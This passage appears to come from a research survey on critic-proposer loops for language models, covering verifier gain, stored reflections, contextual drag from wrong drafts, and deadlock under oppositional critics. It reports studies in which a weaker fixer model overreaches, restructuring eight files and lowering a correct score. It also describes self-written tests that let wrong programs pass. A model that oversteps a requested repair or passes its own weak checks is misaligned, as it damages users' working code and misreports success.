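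Longer comments made Sonnet, the weaker fixer, overreach more. It changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full review and 19 when it received a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9. On one task, Sonnet made a four-line repair after reading the summary, and the score stayed at 16 out of 17. After reading the full review, it restructured eight files, and the score fell to 8. More detailed feedback can therefore harm correct work even when the details are accurate.

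The most effective remedy was changing the fixer's instructions. The original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues identified. Versions that let it skip an issue when it wasn't confident eliminated Sonnet's worst failures but made little difference to Opus.

### Revise, draw again or leave alone

A program doesn't have to ask for a revision when a critic rejects an answer. It can discard the answer and draw a new one, which makes false objections much cheaper. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this arrangement with 37 models and nine sets of problems. If the solver keeps drawing until the verifier accepts, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. They call the improvement over the solver's own accuracy the verifier gain:

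gain = precision of the verifier − accuracy of the solver

Drawing a new answer after each rejection improves accuracy whenever the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. This condition is far easier to meet than the one for revision, because the program replaces a wrongly rejected answer with a fresh attempt instead of an altered version. Drawing again takes extra computation, and it doesn't help with problems the solver never gets right.

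In Tanveer's figures, the critic that rejected 18 correct answers accepted 41 answers, of which 34 (83%) were right, while gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 51 (71%) were right. So the critic that was worse for revision might have been better as a filter. This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' general finding that verifiers from a different model family gave the largest gains and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Tanveer counted reviews that were cut off as acceptances, which may explain some of the conflict. Lu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike, and that mathematical and logical problems benefited most.

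Where a proposer or a person will act on each comment, it makes sense to hold back doubtful ones. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI designed its code reviewer to miss some errors in return for fewer false alarms. They value a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is a cost: the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking the comment, and the cost of a false alarm. Setting this to zero gives the confidence a comment needs:

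P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If the reader is a proposer that acts on every comment, and a false alarm wastes an hour instead of ten minutes because it spoils working code, the threshold rises to 54%. OpenAI's reviewer raised fewer false alarms and caught more critical faults when it could read the whole codebase and run code.

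The remaining option is to skip the critic when the work is probably right. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents at every step of 1,864 runs and let each run continue to the end. They tried four kinds of help: self-reflection, feedback from a critic, the next action from a stronger model, and notes on past failures. In simulated phone and web apps, all four lowered the average score of successful runs when given at a random step. Advice can only hurt a run that is going to succeed, so the researchers built a monitor that limits how many successful runs it disturbs and intervenes only where it predicts the help will improve the result. The monitor raised scores in all 12 settings tested, by an average of 7.8 points over leaving the agents alone.

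## Stored trajectories and repeated errors

A critique helps the proposer only while it remains in the proposer's input. Suppose a loop passes on only the latest critique. In round one the critic refutes answer A, and the proposer switches to B. In round two the critic refutes B. The proposer's input no longer shows that A failed, so the proposer may well return to A. If the loop passes on nothing, the proposer receives only the original task, and a model that always picks its most probable next word will write the same answer again.

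*Feedback That Backfires* measured this extreme case on 24 simulated office tasks, using a model with only half a billion parameters. When the program kept failed commands in the record, 31% of the model's failed commands exactly repeated an earlier one. The share was 80% when the program deleted failed commands from the record. Random sampling would reduce the problem because it can produce a different answer from the same input.

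*A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested partial forgetting on 47 programming problems. GPT-5 or GPT-4 wrote a program, an online judge ran it against hidden tests, and DeepSeek-R1 explained any failure. The program could be revised up to three times. In one condition, the models kept the whole conversation. In the other, the system cleared the conversation before each revision and passed on only the latest test result and DeepSeek-R1's latest hint.

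With the full history, 11.8% of GPT-5's failed revisions failed in the same way as the previous attempt, compared with 41.8% without it. GPT-4's figures were 14.2% and 40.8%. Two failures count as the same if they fall in the same category, such as a wrong answer or a program that runs too slowly, so the measure doesn't show whether the proposer wrote the same program twice. In the main experiment, about 43% of GPT-5's failures with this critic were wrong answers and about 23% were slow programs, so two unrelated failures would share a category about a quarter of the time. The 11.8% rate suggests that a failed revision usually failed in a different way from the previous attempt, though it may not have been closer to a solution. GPT-5 solved 19 problems with the full history and 14 without it, and GPT-4 solved 12 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant.

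### What a program can store

A program can keep a failure in four main forms.

| Form | What the program keeps | Where it can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | Every step, answer and critique, word for word | Later rounds on the same task |
| Critique | The critic's comments without the attempt | Later rounds on the same task |
| Reflection | A short lesson that a model draws from one attempt | Later attempts at the same task, and sometimes similar ones |
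| Rule | A general statement drawn from several attempts | New tasks of the same kind |

*From Storage to Experience* (2026) divides memory into three stages by distance from the original event. In the first, storage, each entry corresponds to one attempt. In the second, a model replaces the attempt with a critique or corrective insight. In the third, the model extracts rules from a group of similar attempts. Tayal and colleagues add executable skills, such as the working programs that the Voyager agent collects for reuse.

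*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) contrasts Reflexion, which keeps each reflection for the task that produced it, with ExpeL, a later method that draws general rules from successes and failures and applies them to new tasks. These rules need upkeep because they last longer than Reflexion's reflections. In ExpeL, a model can add a rule, edit it, or vote it up or down, and the program removes any rule whose vote count reaches zero. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) replaces the votes with a count of the separate attempts that led to the same rule. That count is better evidence than a model's opinion of the rule, although attempts by one model can all contain the same mistake. The same study finds that a weak model needs to be given less of the memory than a strong one.

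### One failed attempt, stored three ways

The table shows three ways to store the first round of the harassment example, in which the proposer mistook a quoted insult for the author's own words.

| Stored as | Text | What it would prevent | What it might wrongly carry forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | The post, the proposer's reasoning, the label and the critique | A return to "harassment" in a later round on this post | The faulty reasoning, ready to copy, and any false objection from a later round |
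| Reflection | "I took a quoted insult for the author's own words. Check who is speaking." | The same misreading of this post or a similar one | A wrong diagnosis, with no transcript left to check it against |
| Rule | "A post that quotes an insult is not harassment." | The same error on every post that quotes an insult | The wrong label for an author who quotes an insult to endorse it |

The rule is the most useful of the three when it is right, but it also does the most harm when it is wrong. Suppose that 40 posts quote an insult, 30 to report it and 10 to join in. A proposer that labels all 40 as harassment gets 10 right. If the rule leads it to label none of them as harassment, it gets the 30 reports right and the other 10 wrong. Its accuracy rises, so the designers may not notice that it now misses every post that joins in the insult.

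The critic later objects, falsely, that the post names the man. This error is easier to correct in a transcript, because the proposer can check the objection against the post. If a model instead writes "I overlooked that the post exposes someone by name" and the program carries only that sentence to other posts, the original post is no longer there to show that the claim is false.

### Reflexion in 2023

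Shinn and colleagues built the best-known loop that stores reflections. Its algorithm has five steps:

1. The actor attempts the task with any stored reflections in its input.
2. The evaluator scores the resulting trajectory. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a comparison with the right answer, a hand-written test for getting stuck, a set of program tests or another model.
3. If the score shows success, the loop ends.
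4. Otherwise, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes down what went wrong and what to try next.
5. The program adds this text to the memory, which holds only the latest one to three reflections, and the actor starts again.

The memory was limited because models of the time could read only short inputs. All the results below are from 2023 and used models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

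In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the program called for a reflection when the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action that got the same response. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that restarted without reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. On 100 questions that required combining facts from supplied passages, GPT-4 went from 68% to 80%, with the answer key deciding when to stop. The results on programming tests were mixed:

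| Test | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Hard Leetcode problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The loss on MBPP in Python came from the evaluator. The model wrote its own tests, and about 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval in Python. On those programs, the loop stopped before the model could write reflections that might have helped.

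Two experiments removed parts of the method. On the questions with supplied passages, accuracy was 8 points higher when the model saw both its last failed attempt and the written reflection than when it saw the attempt alone. On the 50 Rust problems, the model scored 60% with tests but no reflections, no better than GPT-4 alone, and 52% with reflections but no tests. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when a program was correct, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs. Each 8-point difference on the Rust problems represents only four problems.

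One ALFWorld example shows that an agent can succeed after a reflection without following all of its advice. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk, picked up the mug, then went to the second desk and tried to use the lamp there. The reflection concluded that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on the first desk. On the next attempt, the agent again took the mug first, contrary to the advice, but it switched on the lamp at the same desk and succeeded. The note about the lamp's location probably helped.

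Reflexion failed on WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They concluded that the method struggles when a task needs very varied exploration. Reflexion also didn't help starchat-beta, a weak model that scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it.

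### Contextual drag

Storing a failed attempt can also do harm. In the Princeton study *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed one or two wrong solutions in a model's input and measured how much worse it did than with no draft. They tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two tests of academic knowledge, a test of reasoning about code, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle.

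The drafts were realistic model outputs, taken for each task from the three open models that did best on it. Each draft contained the written solution but not the long private reasoning that preceded it. The researchers kept only questions on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. They prompted the model being tested to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give its own solution. Every model answered each question 16 times per condition. Because of the cost, the researchers ran GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the maths tests.

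The table shows scores averaged over the four maths sets. Its last column comes from a follow-up in which the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft was wrong.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, labelled wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 70.7% |
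| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% | 18.9% |

Cheng and colleagues report a typical loss of 10 to 20 points, but GPT-5 lost about 3 and Gemini 3 Pro less than 2. The Gemini figures may include a copying error, because the published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro share the same number in six of twelve places. Losses were often larger outside maths. On one of the knowledge tests, two wrong drafts cut Nemotron-32B's score from 67.3% to 20.1%. On the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two, so a forecast based only on the last answer can miss part of the harm.

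These figures cover only wrong drafts, on questions chosen because good models sometimes fail them. The study shows that a proposer with a wrong answer would often do better to start again than to look at that answer. It doesn't show that revision lowers accuracy overall, because correct drafts generally raised scores by a large amount. For GPT-OSS-20B, though, the harm outweighed the benefit even in an ordinary loop, where the model revised its own answers, right and wrong alike. Its accuracy fell over successive rounds, while a majority vote over independent answers kept improving.

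*Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations where the user doesn't notice the mistake. Models repeat an earlier error, and do so more as the chat grows longer.

### Measuring the resemblance to a wrong draft

Lower scores alone don't show that a model follows the draft, since any extra text might distract it. The Game of 24 allowed a more direct test. The player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of tips or branching points that must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one tree into the other.

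For example, a wrong draft for the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8 might be (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which makes 32. The correct solution (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 has the same tree except for one operation, so the distance is 1. A solution that groups the numbers differently would be further from the draft.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far each wrong draft was from the answers a model gave after reading it, and from the answers it gave without a draft. Across the models, the answers given after reading the draft were closer to it. This was still true when the researchers removed a line in the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. Together with the lower scores, this closeness suggests that the models kept parts of the draft's structure that they should have dropped. Closeness alone isn't a fault, because the best repair may change only one step, as the example shows.

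### Labelling the draft as wrong

The last column of the table shows that labelling the errors for the models did not solve the problem, so a failure to notice them does not fully explain the losses. With the label, Nemotron-32B recovered more than half of its losses and Qwen3-32B about half, but GPT-OSS-20B barely changed and GPT-OSS-120B did worse. On one of the knowledge tests, however, five of the six models given the label scored higher with the rejected draft than with none. This may be because the label ruled out one of the multiple-choice options, but the other knowledge test is also multiple choice and showed no such gain.

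The label gave no reason and did not identify the faulty step. A critic's specific feedback might therefore do more to counter the draft, but the experiment does not show whether it would.

The researchers also looked separately at the runs in which a model itself declared the draft incorrect. In these runs, the Nemotron models often scored higher than they did without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B's score on one maths set fell from 51.9% without a draft to 28.5%. Selecting runs this way makes the models look better than they are, because it favours questions on which the error was easy to see.

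### Partial remedies

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning up the draft before using it. In the first, the model revised the draft. In the second, it wrote a general strategy without looking at the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful. Both usually scored higher than using the raw draft, and the second was more reliable. But each takes at least twice the computation, and it is simpler to delete the draft and ask again. Filtering the draft scored higher than deleting it in only 5 of 18 combinations of model and test, and revising it did so in only 3.

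They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft and, if it found an error, to solve the problem from scratch without referring to the draft. With one wrong draft, its scores on the four maths sets rose by 23.1, 1.9, 5.9 and 6.6 points but stayed below its scores without a draft. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts, since a model that discards drafts more readily will discard some good ones.

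### The text of the failed attempt

*Feedback That Backfires* offers a partial explanation from much smaller models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Its measure, the corrective gain, compares how likely a model is to write a failed command before and after the program records the failure:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here a is the failed command, C the record before it, o the error message, and π the model's probability of writing the command. A negative G means that the record makes the failed command more likely, and G was negative for all six models. When the study compared four possible commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

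To find the cause, the study replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had arrived, but most of the increase remained. The study attributes 83% of the increase to the presence of the command's text, and little to how the model understood the error. A better-worded error message therefore had almost no effect, and the same was true of an instruction not to repeat failed commands.

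Replacing the command with a short description of the failure worked better. On the 24 office tasks, it lowered exact repeats from 31% to 16%, although with so few tasks the difference could be chance. Blocking the model from writing the exact text of a failed command lowered them to 8%. Neither change helped the model complete more tasks. Even when it stopped repeating a wrong command, it often didn't produce the right one.

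These results seem to conflict with those of Tabassum and colleagues, whose proposers repeated fewer types of failure when they kept the full record. Model size explains part of the difference, since wrong drafts also did little harm to GPT-5 in the Princeton study. The comparisons also differ, because Cheng and colleagues compared a wrong draft with a fresh start, whereas Tabassum and colleagues compared a full record with a shorter one that still contained the latest hint. The full record also included all the critic's earlier hints, so the benefit may have come from those hints rather than the failed programs. Testing a loop that kept the hints but dropped the programs would separate the two effects.

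### Memory that lasts beyond one task

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, used reflections to train a model so that it could later work without them. The model attempts a task, receives feedback and writes a reflection. It then tries again, given only the task and the reflection. If the second attempt scores above a threshold, the program stores the reflection for the model to consult when writing reflections on later tasks. Training rewards reflections that lead to good second attempts, and also teaches the model to produce the successful second answer from the task alone.

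To see which parts mattered, the researchers tested one version without the memory and another without the reflection. Without the reflection, the model made its second attempt after seeing the full record of the first and a general instruction to improve. The table gives the final scores, from 0 to 1. FrozenLake and Sokoban are grid puzzles whose rules the model had to work out, and HotpotQA requires searching for facts and combining them.

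| Model and task | Ordinary training | Full method | No memory | No reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

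Removing the reflection lowered the score in all six cases, by up to 0.34. Removing the memory had much less effect, lowering three scores, leaving two unchanged and raising one, Olmo3-7B's on Sokoban, by 0.04. Shi and colleagues suggest that this model wrote inaccurate reflections early on and then reused them from memory in later tasks. The difference is small, and they didn't inspect the stored reflections to confirm this. But the explanation is plausible, because the program stored a reflection when the next attempt succeeded, and as the mug and the lamp showed, an attempt can succeed for reasons other than the advice.

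### Who may write to the record

An agent that judges its own attempts can fill its memory with lessons that are consistent with one another but all wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a proposed remedy in which different models carry out the tasks, another model extracts the lessons, and only lessons that pass a consensus check enter the memory.

A mathematics system called Bolzano uses a simpler division. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, describe a loop with one or more provers, which act as proposers, and a verifier, which acts as the critic. They share three documents. The first holds notes, including conjectures and failed approaches, the second holds detailed candidate proofs, and the third explains the current result to a human reader. Each round runs as follows:

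1. Every prover reads the problem and the documents, and works without seeing what the other provers write in that round.
2. The verifier reads all their work, looks for gaps, and decides what to keep.
3. The program adds the verifier's text to the documents or replaces old text with it. The provers can't change them.
4. A separate model summarises the round for later rounds, but doesn't edit the three documents.

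This arrangement records failed approaches without storing every failed attempt in full, and a prover can't enter its own claim as an established result. The team ran the system on about 3,800 open problems from research papers, with one prover and two or four rounds per problem. It estimates that the system solved about 200. Researchers who wrote the original papers confirmed four results on problems from STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, though they reviewed only the main idea of the proof for two of them.

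The design moves the risk to the verifier, which is also a language model. Zámečník and colleagues warn that if the verifier accepts a false lemma (an intermediate result), the lemma can spread through the documents and later models may repeat it with growing confidence. They didn't compare Bolzano with using the same models directly, so its results don't show how much the shared record contributes.

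### Which forms have been compared

Researchers have tested several pairs of options, mostly in different settings.

| Comparison | Source | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history or latest result and hint | Tabassum and colleagues | Full history repeated fewer types of failure; the gain in problems solved was not significant |
| Last attempt, with or without a reflection | Shinn and colleagues | Adding the reflection gained 8 points |
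| Full first attempt or a reflection on it, in training | Shi and colleagues | The reflection did better in all six cases |
| Failed command or a description of it | *Feedback That Backfires* | The description reduced copying but didn't raise success |
| Wrong draft or no draft | Cheng and colleagues | No draft was usually better, by little for frontier models |

Two studies, three years apart, give fairly good evidence for using reflections rather than raw transcripts. But both used feedback from an answer key or an environment, whereas a critic model can be wrong. Neither measured what happens when a reflection preserves a false objection.

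The evidence on rules is harder to apply. *Auto-Dreamer* runs Reflexion and ExpeL with the same agent, but the two methods differ in which attempts they learn from and how they retrieve lessons, as well as in the form of the lessons they store, so a difference in score wouldn't show the effect of form alone. None of these studies takes one set of failed attempts and gives the same proposer the transcript, the critique, the reflection and the rule in turn. Such a test should include some false critiques and measure performance on new tasks as well as repeated ones, because most of a rule's benefit and harm can occur on tasks the critic has never reviewed.

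## Oppositional critics and blocked consensus

A critic may raise a false objection by mistake or because its instructions require it to object. A fault-finding critic looks for errors and accepts the proposal if it finds none, whereas an oppositional critic has to disagree whatever it finds. The wording of a prompt can turn one into the other. "List the errors in this answer" implies that there are some, while "list any errors, and accept the answer if there are none" lets the critic accept a correct answer.

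*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) uses several kinds of critic to make models' replies to harmful requests safer. A "Devil" agent rejects every reply, safe or unsafe, and an "Angel" agent defends it. The model that wrote the reply then reconsiders. In a separate arrangement, a "Socratic" agent asks for evidence, examples and clarification without having to oppose anything.

### Dissent on a wrong answer and on a right one

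Required dissent is meant to stop models from agreeing too early on a shared mistake. If the critic misreads a post the same way the proposer did, it accepts the wrong label and the loop ends. A critic that has to argue for the opposite label must look for evidence, and may find the sentence that both models misread.

Early agreement is common. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined two systems in which several models discuss a medical question, and found that the models settled on an answer without real discussion in 61% to 89% of hard cases. It is less clear that this silence causes errors. On one test, silent cases made up 64% of one system's answers and 62% of its wrong answers. For the other system, the figures were 61% and 68%. The paper reports a significant link between silence and error, but these shares suggest a weak one.

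The argument against required dissent is that an objection carries no information if the critic would have raised it regardless. Suppose a proposer labels 1,000 posts and gets 700 right. A fault-finding critic that rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones will reject 240 wrong labels and 140 right ones. A rejected label has a 63% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for an accepted one. An oppositional critic rejects all 1,000 labels, so a rejected label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the same as before the review.

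This applies to the critic's verdict, but its reasons may still be useful. One exchange in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* concerns a woman who walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3. The first debater averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The second debater, whose prompt told it to disagree, objected that nobody could work out the average without knowing the distance. That isn't true, because the distance cancels out, but the objection led the debaters to divide total distance by total time:

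2d / (d/1 + d/3) = 1.5

So an imperfect objection led to the correction of a wrong answer. If the first debater had correctly answered 1.5, the second would still have had to disagree, and could have raised the same objection about the missing distance. A proposer that understood the algebra would have dismissed the objection, but a less confident one might have withdrawn its correct answer.

The value of required dissent therefore depends on how well the proposer can tell good reasons from bad ones and how often its first answer is wrong. As in any round, accuracy rises only if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

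If the proposer starts at 70% accuracy, a wrong answer must be at least 2.3 times as likely to be corrected as a right answer is to be made wrong, or accuracy will fall. GPT-3.5 started at 26% on the trick arithmetic questions that Liang and colleagues collected, where a ratio of 0.36 is enough. Opposition could therefore help there even if the model was poor at judging objections. In their test, accuracy rose to 37.0% with debate, compared with 29.5% for a vote over independent answers.

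### Four levels of disagreement in 2023

Liang and colleagues also varied how much disagreement the prompt demanded. They used four instructions:

| Level | What the prompt told both debaters |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Reach full consensus on every point |
| 1 | Disagree on most things, with a little agreement on minor points |
| 2, the default | There is no need to agree fully, because the aim is to find the correct answer |
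| 3 | Disagree on every point, with no consensus at all |

The researchers measured the quality of translations from Chinese, not the accuracy of answers. They found that the debaters needed some disagreement to do well, but level 3, which produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, did not give the best translations. They suggest that debaters who can never agree end up trying to win instead of looking for the truth.

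The experiment is only weak evidence in favor of moderate disagreement. Debaters are told to disagree more at level 1 than at level 2, so the levels are not in order of disagreement. The level 2 instruction is also the only one that mentions finding the correct answer, which could have helped regardless of how much the debaters disagreed.

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, retested this method with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, including medical exams, science and chess. Its final answers were on average less accurate than the first debater's opening answers, while two other debating methods improved on their opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute the drop to the second debater, which has to disagree even when the first is right. This would be expected, since a single GPT-3.5 model already answered about 60% to 75% of the medical questions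 correctly, leaving more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

They then used prompts to tell the models how often to agree. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, this raised the method's performance by about 15% and that of Du and colleagues' peer debate by about 5%. An agent that agrees at a fixed rate isn't judging the answer either, so some of the gain may come from agents interfering less with right answers.

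### Hostile words and unchanged choices

Those results come from older models. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used much newer ones to test whether the disagreement models express affects what they choose. The study used 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl.

Two or three models first answered each question separately. They then replied to one another in turn, and a program gave each reply one of three instructions:

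- Friendly: look for common ground, and concede where the other side has a point.
- Neutral: no added instruction about tone.
- Hostile: test every position hard, and don't agree without a substantive reason.

With each reply, the model recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering, its current choice among the survey's options, and its position in its own words. The other models saw only the reply. Each group consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or models from three developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). The table covers the debates between two members of each group.

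| Group | Strongly agreed, friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Switched option in a turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Different developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

The hostile instruction strongly affected what the models wrote. A separate model rated a sample of the replies without seeing the labels or instructions, and its ratings matched the labels in 82% to 92% of cases. But in every group, the most common reply under a hostile instruction was still qualified agreement. In the two-member debates, qualified disagreement made up 43.7% of these replies among models from different developers and 12.0% among copies of one model. Only 9 of 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement.

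Qian compared each model's first choice with its choice the last time it spoke, and the two were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the group. Each debate mixed the three tones, so this comparison doesn't show whether hostile debates changed more choices than friendly ones.

Most switches came after a model accepted an objection. When a model reported strong agreement after another model objected, it switched options in all 35 cases in the GPT-5.6 groups and in 11 of 20 cases in the mixed group. When it kept disagreeing, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

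The hostile instruction still let a model agree if it had a good reason, so the critic it described was demanding rather than oppositional. In a further experiment that came closer to required dissent, Qian went back to 300 points in the mixed group's debates and privately told one model to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other model then replied without seeing that instruction.

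| | Original debate | Forced opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger strongly agreed | 52.3% | 0% |
| Other model strongly agreed | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Other model leaned towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Other model changed its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Other model's written conclusion changed | 5.0% | 6.7% |

In 300 cases, the rise from 6.4% to 7.7% amounts to about four more changes. Forced opposition did weaken Qwen3.8-27B's support for its own reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model rated its earlier statement 6.76 after a neutral filler text and 5.54 after a forced objection. In the original debates, the other model's reply lowered the rating only to 6.26. Inkling's ratings hardly changed.

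These were opinion questions without right answers, so the study doesn't measure accuracy. A model that keeps its choice might be reasonably steady or too rigid, and Qian doesn't try to distinguish the two. The steadiness may also be limited to opinion questions, since Claude accepted nearly all of a critic's points in the data-cleaning tests described earlier.

Qian suggests that the models rarely persuaded each other because they had the same prompt and similar knowledge. In one of the few successful cases, a model pointed out an ordinary reading of the survey question that the other had not considered. If so, designers should give critics different information or tools instead of telling them to be hostile. Qian did not test this idea, but it fits the data-cleaning results, where a critic did better once it could run code.

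### When every critic has to approve

Opposition can stop a loop from finishing even if it never changes the proposer's judgement. Many loops end only when the critics approve, and the chance of a false rejection rises quickly as critics are added.

Suppose that three critics review a sound proposal and that each independently rejects it 30% of the time. The chance that all three approve in one round is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If the proposer rightly leaves the proposal unchanged and the critics review it afresh each time, the chance that all three approve in at least one of three rounds is

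1 − (1 − 0.343)³ = 72%

The other 28% of sound proposals end in deadlock. If one of the three critics always objects, no proposal is approved, however many rounds the program allows.

A more lenient rule reduces deadlock but lets more unsound proposals through. The table assumes that each ordinary critic also approves an unsound proposal 40% of the time.

| Rule | Sound proposal, one round | Sound, within three rounds | Unsound, within three rounds |
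| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must approve | 34% | 72% | 18% |
| Two of three must approve | 78% | 99% | 73% |
| All three, but one always objects | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two of three, but one always objects | 49% | 87% | 41% |

Under the two-of-three rule, a permanent objector makes the test stricter, because both of the other critics then have to approve. Removing the objector and requiring the other two to approve would have the same effect with less computation.

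Real critics are not independent. A critic that falsely rejects a proposal in round one may well repeat the objection in round two. If every critic always repeated its first verdict, the chance of unanimous approval would stay at 34% after any number of rounds. Three copies of one model might also make the same mistakes, which would bring the chance closer to 70%.

Reviewers can also block a loop when their objections are sound. *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, from the software security vendor Contrast Security, describes a single run of the company's own review process, so it can't show how common the problem is. An agent had to build a safer way for users to change their email address, with a password check and a confirmation message. It built the new process correctly but left open an old route that let anyone updating a user record change the address directly.

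The reviewers agreed that this was a security hole but proposed different repairs. One said the program should reject requests that contained an email address, another said it should strip the address out, and a third said it should ignore the address. The agent received these proposals as a flat list and chose to reject the requests, which broke other parts of the software that routinely sent the whole record back. It repaired that damage in the second round, but the hole remained. After three rounds, the reviewers had 37 open findings, 7 of them serious enough to block release.

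Contrast Security reports that most of its runs converge, and advises handing a run to a person if the number of blocking findings did not fall between the last two rounds. A simpler precaution would be to have one reviewer merge the proposed repairs into a single instruction before the agent sees them.

### Groups that never settle

Models can fail to agree even when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random number between 0 and 50. The group had to agree on one of these numbers, and no number was better than another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

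With only cooperative agents, 41.6% of the runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

Some prompts warned that the group might contain agents trying to prevent agreement. Even when the group contained none, the warning lowered Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time it took to agree. Telling critics to be suspicious could plausibly have a similar effect in a critique loop, though this game had no critic and no proposal to get right.

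Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real disrupters to a group of eight cooperative agents. Even one disrupter made the success rate collapse. The groups that failed mostly ran out of rounds and rarely settled on an invalid number. An oppositional critic causes the same kind of failure in a loop that needs its approval.

A follow-up study, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared such groups with what computer scientists had already proved about unreliable machines. If every machine can message every other, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists exactly when

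N ≥ 3B + 1

where N is the total number of machines and B the number of disrupters. The theorem promises only that a suitable procedure exists, not that machines will agree by any procedure they happen to follow.

Anand and Pappas used 15 cooperative agents, so agreement was possible in principle with up to seven disrupters. The agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. With six disrupters, the cooperative agents did not agree in any of 10 runs, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

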